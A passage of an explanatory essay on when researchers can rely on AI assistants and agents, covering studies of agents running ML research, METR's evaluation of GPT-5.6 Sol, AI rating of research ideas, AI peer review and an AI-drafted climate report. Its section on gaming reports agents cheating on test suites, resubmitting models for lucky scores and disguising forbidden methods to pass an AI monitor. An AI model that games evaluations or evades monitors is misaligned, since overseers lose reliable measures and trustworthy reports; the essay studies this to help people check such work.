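These figures overstate the problem for everyday questions. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so a model well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on the exam. But research questions are often hard for models too, and a researcher usually can't tell in advance which of hers the assistant will get wrong.

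Developers can train models to decline questions more often. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model answered, the newer one got 46% right and the older one 24%. The newer model is much better for someone who can't check the answers, even though it got slightly fewer questions right overall. Still, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Newer models have since replaced both, so a researcher should measure the one she uses.

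Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models could become as reliable as AlphaFold. He thinks narrow systems are ahead mainly because it is easier to build checks around them. One check that carries over is to ask the same question many times. He discusses GenCast, an AI weather forecasting system that produces a set of forecasts from different random starting points. The spread among them matches the size of its actual errors well. A researcher can similarly put her question to an assistant in ten fresh sessions and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less informative, because all ten sessions may share a mistake. Weather centres can check how well the spread predicts error by comparing yesterday's forecasts with today's weather, but she has no such comparison for most of her questions.

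She can also let the assistant pass suitable questions to narrower tools. Rathkopf describes an early framework, Virtual Labs, in which language models propose hypotheses and criticise and refine one another's proposals. They then send the proposals to programs such as AlphaFold, and people test the resulting predictions in the laboratory. The biologist can then rely on AlphaFold's record for the protein's shape, but she has only the assistant's record to rely on for the choice of protein and for what the shape means. If the assistant says the predicted structure shows an open pocket, she should open the file and check the scores of the residues around it.

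## AI agents that run machine-learning experiments

An agent is an assistant that carries out many steps of a task on its own. In machine learning, an agent can read the literature, write a training program, run it on rented computers and write a paper about the results. A biologist with a structure predicted by AlphaFold can look up a confidence score for each part of it. Someone who receives a paper from an agent has to decide whether to trust dozens of claims, from "the program ran" to "this method works", without such scores.

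Two 2026 studies gave entire research projects to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the agents' best methods beat the ideas of experienced researchers, but in the other, experts rejected both papers the agents wrote.

### Ten problems with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether agents could correct ten alignment failures, ways in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users want.

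| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that a trick disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Contradicts, under pressure, what it answers to a neutral question |
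| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different demographic groups |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model that showed the problem. An agent would propose a way to train the model further, describe the method in a short paper, spend about 30 minutes training, and submit the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on one another's results. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

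Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the scoring program worked out how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If the fractions are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. A method also had to pass a check on general ability, which covered academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

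Scores rose on all ten failures. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while the best for sycophancy closed about 26%. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. In nearly all cases, the misbehaviour decreased in audits where another AI system invented new conversations to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question.

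However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted each idea once, while the agents could see a score, adjust the method and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how good the winning method is. If, for illustration, 150 methods all had a true score of 20 and noise typically moved a measured score by 3 points, the best measured score would be about 28. Luck can't explain the whole result, since the winners also did well on tests that the agents hadn't been optimising for, but it makes the margin over the researchers hard to interpret.

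Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search through many methods, and people refine the best ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $150 for a researcher.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent, along with $3,000 worth of language-model use, computers for experiments, and six days. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

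One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each trait by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm should go off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

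The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computer set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team intervened to fix a bug in the software around the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but they scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

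Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead was essentially a method that others had already published. The alarm did better than competing methods on artificially altered data, but only a little better than chance on data with real changes. The agent had also written its own version of one competing method for the comparison, though the original code was public.

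David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and that the results did not extend to ten. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. According to the paper, adjusting weights worked no better than an existing technique, which left the purpose of the new approach unclear. Both reviewers found the papers hard to read.

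Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had spent months on approaches of their own. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the main objections don't depend on the reviewers' preferences, since a few failed signals don't show that the next one will fail. The team also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software set-up and found most of the same weaknesses in its work, though this agent did look for data with real changes. The team plans to test newer models.

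### Who chose the test

In Chen and colleagues' study, people decided what counted as success before the agents started. For each benchmark, they inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the questions brought out the behaviour they wanted to measure. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to choose the data and the measurements and decide when they had shown enough, and the reviewers criticised those choices. So an agent's good record on problems where people define success is weak evidence of how well it will do when it has to design the test itself.

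Results can also go wrong when people give the agents a poor metric. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In an experiment with a larger model, one method scored 48 points, against 22 for the eventual winner, but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this shortcut and were measuring refusals, so they rejected the method. Without that check, the agents would have reported the 48 points, which would have been accurate but misleading.

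### Sorting the claims in a report

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a model less sycophantic, and its report contains these claims:

| Claim | What she would have to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The training program ran to the end | Look at the log | Cheap check |
| The score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 | Rerun the scoring program | Cheap check |
| The training data contain no test questions | Search the data for them | Cheap check |
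| The benchmark measures sycophancy | Read the questions and consider what else could raise the score | Judgment |
| The model now keeps to its own view under pressure | Think of other explanations and test them | Judgment |
| The method is better than existing ones | Know the existing ones and whether the comparison was fair | Judgment |

An agent can write "our method reduced sycophancy by 25%", which combines a claim about the benchmark score with the assumption that the benchmark measures sycophancy. Once a researcher has rerun the scoring program, she no longer has to defer to the agent about the score. But if she accepts that the benchmark measures sycophancy because the report takes it for granted, she has deferred on a question where the agent may have no track record.

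Reports written by people call for the same care. Chen and colleagues say that their methods largely preserved general ability, because every winning method passed the check. Yet the score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. If the falls were only noise, we would expect the score to rise on some failures, but it rose on none. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged. The methods therefore probably did some harm, even though they passed.

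Reviews by another AI system may not be a good substitute for the researcher's own judgment. Kirgis's agents received many rounds of AI reviews, which raised a lot of the objections that experts raised later. But the reviews listed the serious objections among minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports. The reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether it recognises bad papers or rejects everything.

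A convincing report with errors nobody notices is more dangerous than a bad one that experts reject. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce such convincing but wrong reports if they took over alignment research as a whole, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### When an agent games the score

An agent's record on scored tasks is only useful if the score reflects honest solutions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it sets a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a skilled person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

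P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It describes how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may finish them much faster or slower.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

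Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. The second column of the table shows the model's success rate in this made-up example, and the other columns show METR's actual estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
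| Leave out | 6 of 12 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 14 of 20 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It also depends on METR having caught the cheating. The highest includes credit for work the model didn't do, and is far outside the range where METR thinks its tasks give reliable answers. The suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to METR's January 2026 announcement of the current version. The estimate that leaves out the cheating has such a wide interval because it discards all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect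 how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in someone else's project.

METR therefore relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

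A researcher deciding when to believe an agent most needs to know how often a reported success is real. In the example, the scoring program would have passed 14 tasks, but only 6 were honest solutions, so a pass would be real 43% of the time. If nobody had looked for cheating, the agent's recorded success rate would have been 70%, and she would have trusted it far too much. Test makers can correct such a record once someone finds the loophole. For example, METR's January update changed or removed some tasks that were easy to game.

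Cheating was much rarer in the two studies of whole research projects. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other runs, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the AI monitor that approved each run. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of this sort, perhaps because papers weren't judged by a single number.

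### Checking an agent's work

A researcher can start by rerunning the main result herself, using the raw data and a new random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). This would expose an invented figure, and usually one that was due to chance. She can only do it if the agent kept the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that do research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or detailed logs needed to reproduce a run. It is easiest to ask the agent to save these before it starts. Rerunning can't help with a bad measurement, though. The word counts in the personality paper could come out the same every time and still not measure personality.

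She can also hold back a test that the agent doesn't know about. If it knows that she will measure sycophancy with two benchmarks, she can use a third, preferably with a different kind of question. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a single benchmark, a test like this exposed the method that had closed 71% of the gap. The test loses its value if she uses it repeatedly to choose between methods, because she will then be selecting for luck on that test too. Chen and colleagues used their extra benchmark to choose which method to test further, so their final test was the audits, which had played no part in that choice.

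Reading the log can reveal what the finished report leaves out, such as how many times the agent ran the scoring program and which ideas it dropped. Kirgis's personality agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. A researcher who saw this would know that the agent had hardly tested the alternatives, even if she didn't know which method was best. AI monitors can read far more of the log than she can, but Chen and colleagues used Claude models to monitor Claude agents, and a monitor may overlook behaviour that a similar model would think acceptable. A clean log can mean either that the agent behaved well or that it hid its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later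 models showed much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

An agent may produce more runs than anyone can read, but a researcher can use a random sample to put an upper limit on the share that are faulty. If a share p of the runs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose she reads 30 randomly chosen runs and finds no faults. If 9.5% of all the runs were faulty, this would happen only 5% of the time, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% are faulty. When she finds no faults, dividing 3 by the number of runs she read gives nearly the same limit.

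| Runs read at random | Upper limit if none is faulty | Upper limit if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Small samples easily miss rare problems. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. Someone who read 30 of those runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing no cheating, and would have needed to read about 120 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Readers can also miss faults in the runs they do read. If a reader who recognises every fault finds none in 30 runs, she can be 95% confident that at most about 9.5% of all runs are faulty. If she recognises only half of the faults, that limit rises to about 19%.

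The researcher should draw the sample of runs herself, because an agent that picks them could pick the good ones. She should also read the highest-scoring run in full. The report usually relies on that run, and it is more likely to be faulty than a typical run because cheating and luck both make a high score more likely.

She can't tell from these checks whether the agent measured the right thing. That takes someone who knows the subject, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a thorough review takes an expert days. She can save much of that time by judging the test before the agent runs it, using a page in which the agent says what it will measure, on which data, and what result would count against its hypothesis. Chen's agents had to describe each method before training and could not change the description once they saw the score. If Africa had seen a page like that on the first day, he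 could have objected to the word counts and the five hand-picked traits before the agent spent six days on them.

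## Rating research ideas

Before an agent spends six days on a project, someone has to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. Researchers make this judgment whenever they choose a topic, award a grant or review a paper, and an assistant will make it for anyone who asks. If the epidemiologist pastes in ten project ideas, she gets a score and a paragraph of reasons for each. She can't check a score by rerunning it, as she could an agent's experiment, and it may take years to learn whether a highly rated idea was any good.

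### Scientists rate AI-written ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared AI ratings of ideas with those of working scientists. They began with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a language model wrote out the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The team then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked them for new hypotheses. One puzzle was why loans for which a whole group is liable have higher repayment rates than individual loans to similar borrowers. The human authors' hypothesis was that group members watch one another and press each other to repay.

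The team emailed 112,101 authors, sending each five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ from one another. Authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. About 6% of those invited took part (6,749 scientists), and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who answered resembled those who didn't in age, productivity, citations and past use of AI, but they may have differed in how they felt about AI.

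These scientists knew their subjects but weren't neutral. Among ideas they rated as equally good, they were more willing to adopt the ones that resembled their own hypotheses. They also rated such ideas as more likely to be true. Some of this may be knowledge rather than bias, because an author who has just found support for a hypothesis has reason to believe similar ones. In deciding what to adopt, the scientists gave an idea's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty or feasibility, so they tended to choose safe ideas over surprising ones.

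Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Every model proposed them even less often, including those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think this is because journals mostly publish positive findings, so the models were trained on few negative ones. If a researcher has an assistant propose ideas and then rank them, null hypotheses will seldom be on the list, so the researcher will seldom test whether an effect exists at all.

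### How closely AI judges matched the scientists

Bao's team then asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a research agent that was built on OpenAI's o4-mini and could look things up. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

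The AI ratings bunched just above the middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very high or very low scores. Urging the models to use the extremes barely helped. Bunching makes a score nearly useless to the person who receives it. If an assistant gives a 7 to 80% of good ideas and 70% of bad ones, a 7 raises the probability that an idea is good from 50% to only 53%. Bunching isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since a judge who can't tell ideas apart is right to rate them alike.

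Direct comparisons worked somewhat better. When the team asked which of two hypotheses was better, the models agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the models' choices were unstable when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

The team also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings and tested it on pairs of hypotheses it hadn't seen. In biology, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For a human comparison, Bao and colleagues analyzed 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that a second reviewer ranked two papers in the same order as the first 61% of the time.

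The 61% baseline for agreement between scientists is too low to conclude that the trained model agrees with scientists more than they agree with each other. The "first reviewers" of two papers were usually different people, and one may have been harsher, which adds noise. In the survey, by contrast, a single scientist rated both ideas. Bao and colleagues accept that 61% understates human agreement and treat it as a minimum for a good model. The training also worked less well where they had little data. In chemistry, a model trained only on chemists' ratings was right about feasibility 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

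The result does show that ordinary assistants' poor agreement with scientists isn't inevitable, and that some of what people call research taste can be learned from examples. But a model trained to predict scientists' ratings will presumably also learn their leanings, such as judging familiar ideas more probable. Deferring to it would be like deferring to a typical scientist in the field. That could help the epidemiologist judge a project in wastewater chemistry, but would help her much less with one in her own specialty.

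### Newer models

The three judges were well behind the best models of late 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a much newer model on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only strongly held judgments. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 60%.

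With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 clearly did worse than the researchers but may have done little better than guessing. A commenter on LessWrong, where the team presented *TASTE*, thought that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model produced little text and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

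Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Each model read about a machine-learning project's goal and results, then chose between two next steps, one suggested in the project's own paper and one taken from a similar paper. The models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the suggestion from the project's own paper both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs. In 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs, they changed their choice when the order changed.

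Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in one order only, and chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't compare the two sets of figures directly, but a rough conversion is possible. A model that switches with the order picks the authors' suggestion in one of the two orders, so its rate for a single showing is

(share chosen both times) + ½ × (share that switched).

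This puts the eight models' agreement with the authors between about 54% and 76%, so some of them may match the authors more often than the human participants did. That is weak evidence of good taste, though, because a rule that always chose the suggestion worded more like the project description would have matched the authors on 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did.

### Why agreement does not settle who is better

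All these studies measure how often an AI system agrees with people. Let h be the chance that a scientist picks the better of two ideas and a the chance that the AI does. If their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

g = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

Swapping h and a leaves g unchanged. An agreement rate of 60% therefore fits all of these cases:

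| Scientist picks the better idea | AI picks the better idea | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 90% | 60% |

Agreement among the scientists might show which case is real. If two researchers like those in the AI safety study agree 77% of the time and their errors are independent, each must be right about 87% of the time. Fable 5, which agrees with the researchers 60% of the time, would then be right about 64% of the time, so researchers should not defer to it.

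But people in the same field learn from the same papers and teachers, and these researchers had discussed their disagreements before they settled on their scores. If they have similar tastes, they can agree often and still be wrong together, as the epidemiologist and her assistant could. They could agree with each other 77% of the time even if each were right only 60% of the time. An AI that was always right would then agree with them 60% of the time, the same rate as Fable 5.

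I don't think anyone should believe that Fable 5 is always right about research proposals. Experienced researchers have seen many similar projects succeed or fail, so their judgment is based partly on results. The earlier models' instability is also evidence against them, whether or not the experts are right, because ratings that change with the wording or order of the question can't be tracking quality very closely. Still, low agreement alone doesn't show that the AI ratings were worse than the scientists'.

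### A record made in advance

To show that an assistant rates research ideas better than people do, someone would have to record both sets of ratings and later compare them with how the ideas turned out. There are several ways to measure success, and each captures only part of what "promising" means.

Experimental results give the clearest evidence of how well an AI rates research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark scores to test whether models can predict which idea in each pair did better. After training on such pairs, small models beat much larger leading ones. The best test would use unpublished results, as the CASP competition does for protein structures. Even then, a method could score higher on a benchmark without being worth a year of a researcher's time.

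Citations come closer to measuring whether an idea mattered. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two papers other researchers will cite more. *TastyBench* found that models close to the best at the time were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, but it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Trehan and Chopra point out that citations partly reflect how well known the laboratory is and where the paper appeared.

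Replication avoids some of these problems. If a team commits to repeating fifty published experiments whatever the forecasts, every forecast gets tested and nobody's reputation affects the result. This would show who is better at judging whether a claim is true, but not who is better at judging whether it was worth investigating.

One could also check whether a model anticipates what a field does next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from AI. Predicting what people will work on is evidently a different skill from proposing good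 ideas.

The reviewers gave the AI proposals 50 points out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. They gave even lower scores to proposals that resembled no human paper, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but hiding the source from the reviewers had little effect, since they guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-written, against 39% of the papers. People trained in the field would also think an unfamiliar idea was unlikely to succeed, whether or not it was good.

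Any such record has two further problems. Most ideas never get an outcome, because researchers pursue the ones they already rate highly. The record also needs about 200 settled pairs to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a judge who picks the better idea 60% of the time from a coin toss. A research group that settles ten pairs a year would need twenty years, and the assistant would have been replaced by then.

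### AI reviewers at conferences

Peer reviewers make the same judgment about finished papers, and computer science conferences have begun trying AI reviewers. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference had an AI system write one clearly labelled review, with no score, for each of 22,977 submitted papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that this took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues. About half thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. A reader can check a claimed technical error against the paper, but nobody has yet shown that AI systems are good at judging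 how much an error matters.

Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI agents, relied on AI judgment much more heavily. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), three language models scored 253 submissions, and only the 79 with an average of at least 4 out of 6 went to human experts, who accepted 48 (61%). Because the experts never saw the other 174 papers, this acceptance rate doesn't show whether the AI scores picked out better papers than random selection would have.

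In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a randomized trial in which some reviewers could not use language models and others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports almost no difference in scores or decisions between the two policies. This is weak evidence about AI judgment, because both policies forbade reviewers to delegate their assessment of a paper. In a survey afterwards, however, 36.5% of reviewers under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use, and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model. An author who receives three reviews may therefore have fewer than three independent opinions.

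In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems should not write reviews, partly because AI reviews are too alike. Among reviews of different ICLR 2026 submissions, those written entirely by AI resembled one another more than the others did. In a simulation with 60 papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

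Their other reason is that authors can game the scores. They had a language model rewrite the 60 papers using the AI reviews, without new experiments or human help. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support. This is stronger evidence against the scores than a low correlation with human scores, because an invented interpretation shouldn't improve a paper under any standard of quality. Polish may sway human reviewers too, but authors can't test rewrites on them as cheaply.

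Baumann and colleagues also report that averaged human scores were better than averaged AI scores at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. The comparison partly measures the scores' influence on the decisions, since area chairs had the scores when they made them. Human reviews also outnumbered AI reviews by nearly four to one across the conference, so the human averages were usually less noisy.

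Human reviewers are unreliable too. Experiments at NeurIPS, another large conference, suggested that a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But Baumann and colleagues argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data make the same ones. In their simulation, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

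This is a good argument against replacing a panel of people with several copies of a model, but a weaker one against adding one AI review to three human ones. Even a less accurate judge can help if its errors are independent and it does better than chance. Conferences haven't measured whether AI reviewers do better than chance at spotting important work. NeurIPS is running a trial in which area chairs grade reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had AI help. The trial may show whether AI help makes reviews more convincing to area chairs, but it won't show whether the reviewers were right about the papers.

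### Using a rating without deferring to it

The epidemiologist can try similar tests on her ten project ideas by asking the assistant to compare them in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, and rewriting the descriptions so that her favourite isn't the best written. If the ranking changes, she should ignore it. If it holds, the assistant is consistent, but she still has no record showing that its favourites turn out well. Consistency alone justifies at most a small shift in her opinion, and perhaps using the ranking to decide which idea to read up on first.

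A researcher can learn more from an AI assistant's reasons than from its scores. A rating of "promising" combines claims about whether anyone has already done the work, whether enough data exist, how long it would take and whether anyone would use the result. She can check the first two in an afternoon. If the assistant gives her proposed delay model a low rating because two groups have already tried it without success, she can check whether those groups had the hospital records that she has.

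## A climate assessment drafted with an AI: accepting conclusions and adopting a framing

The epidemiologist brought the assistant ten ideas of her own, but often the researcher starts from the assistant's draft. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), thirteen climate scientists worked this way on a question that no experiment can settle.

### Thirteen scientists and a draft

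The question was how stable the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Some studies suggest that fresh water from melting ice could push it past a tipping point and cause it to collapse, while others suggest that it is fairly stable. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, and researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on the Atlantic. Buck and colleagues call such a question verification-poor, meaning that nobody can test an answer directly or soon, so the best available standard is the considered judgment of experts.

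For five weeks in late 2025, the scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. The assistant wrote an outline, which eight of the scientists edited. It then used a collection of about 1,660 papers to expand the outline into draft sections, which the scientists revised in groups. Finally, it merged the sections, and four scientists made a last pass.

| | Assistant's first version | Final version |
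|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 words | 2,107 words |
| Report | 3,475 words | 7,918 words |
| References in the report | 26 | 67 |

The group produced 104 versions in about 46.5 hours of logged time. Most of those who estimated the time needed without the assistant said 100 to 200 hours. Their estimates are guesses made afterwards, and the log leaves out work the scientists did outside the tool, such as proofreading offline.

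### What survived from the first draft

Buck and colleagues matched sentences in the assistant's draft with sentences in the final report that expressed the same theme. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 had a match, so 93.9% of the draft survived in some form. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 had no match in the draft, which is the basis for the claim that the scientists contributed 58.3% of the content.

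That figure measures how much the group added after the first draft, not who wrote the additions. About 80% of all revisions came from the assistant, working on the scientists' instructions. By Gemini's own estimate, the AI contributed about a quarter of the content of the revisions, but Buck and colleagues say they can't easily validate this.

The 93.9% survival figure also needs care, because two sentences can share a theme but make different claims. The assistant's draft said that scientists had reached a consensus that the AMOC is weakening and that human influence is a significant cause. The final version says only that several lines of evidence suggest it may have weakened since the mid-twentieth century. Buck and colleagues present these as a matched pair, so a sentence whose main claim the scientists rejected seems to count as retained. The figure is therefore evidence that the assistant's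 topics survived, but not that its conclusions did.

Of the 82 points in the assistant's outline, 81 had a match in the scientists' edited version. The scientists added 45 points, moved the mitigation section into the risks section, and stated in each main section how confident the group was. They kept the assistant's title, "Tipping Points, Uncertainties, and Impacts".

The scientists noticed some problems with how the outline framed the subject. One objected that it already listed key findings: "We should not be prejudging the findings we develop." The edited outline kept its key findings, with a note that the confidence levels were placeholders. Another scientist wanted a section reorganised around risk. The scientists later cut a description of the AMOC as a "conveyor belt" and dropped "Recent Slowdown" from a section heading. But the claim of consensus was already a short bullet point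 in the assistant's first outline. The scientists left it in when they edited the outline and removed it only after the assistant had expanded it into a full sentence.

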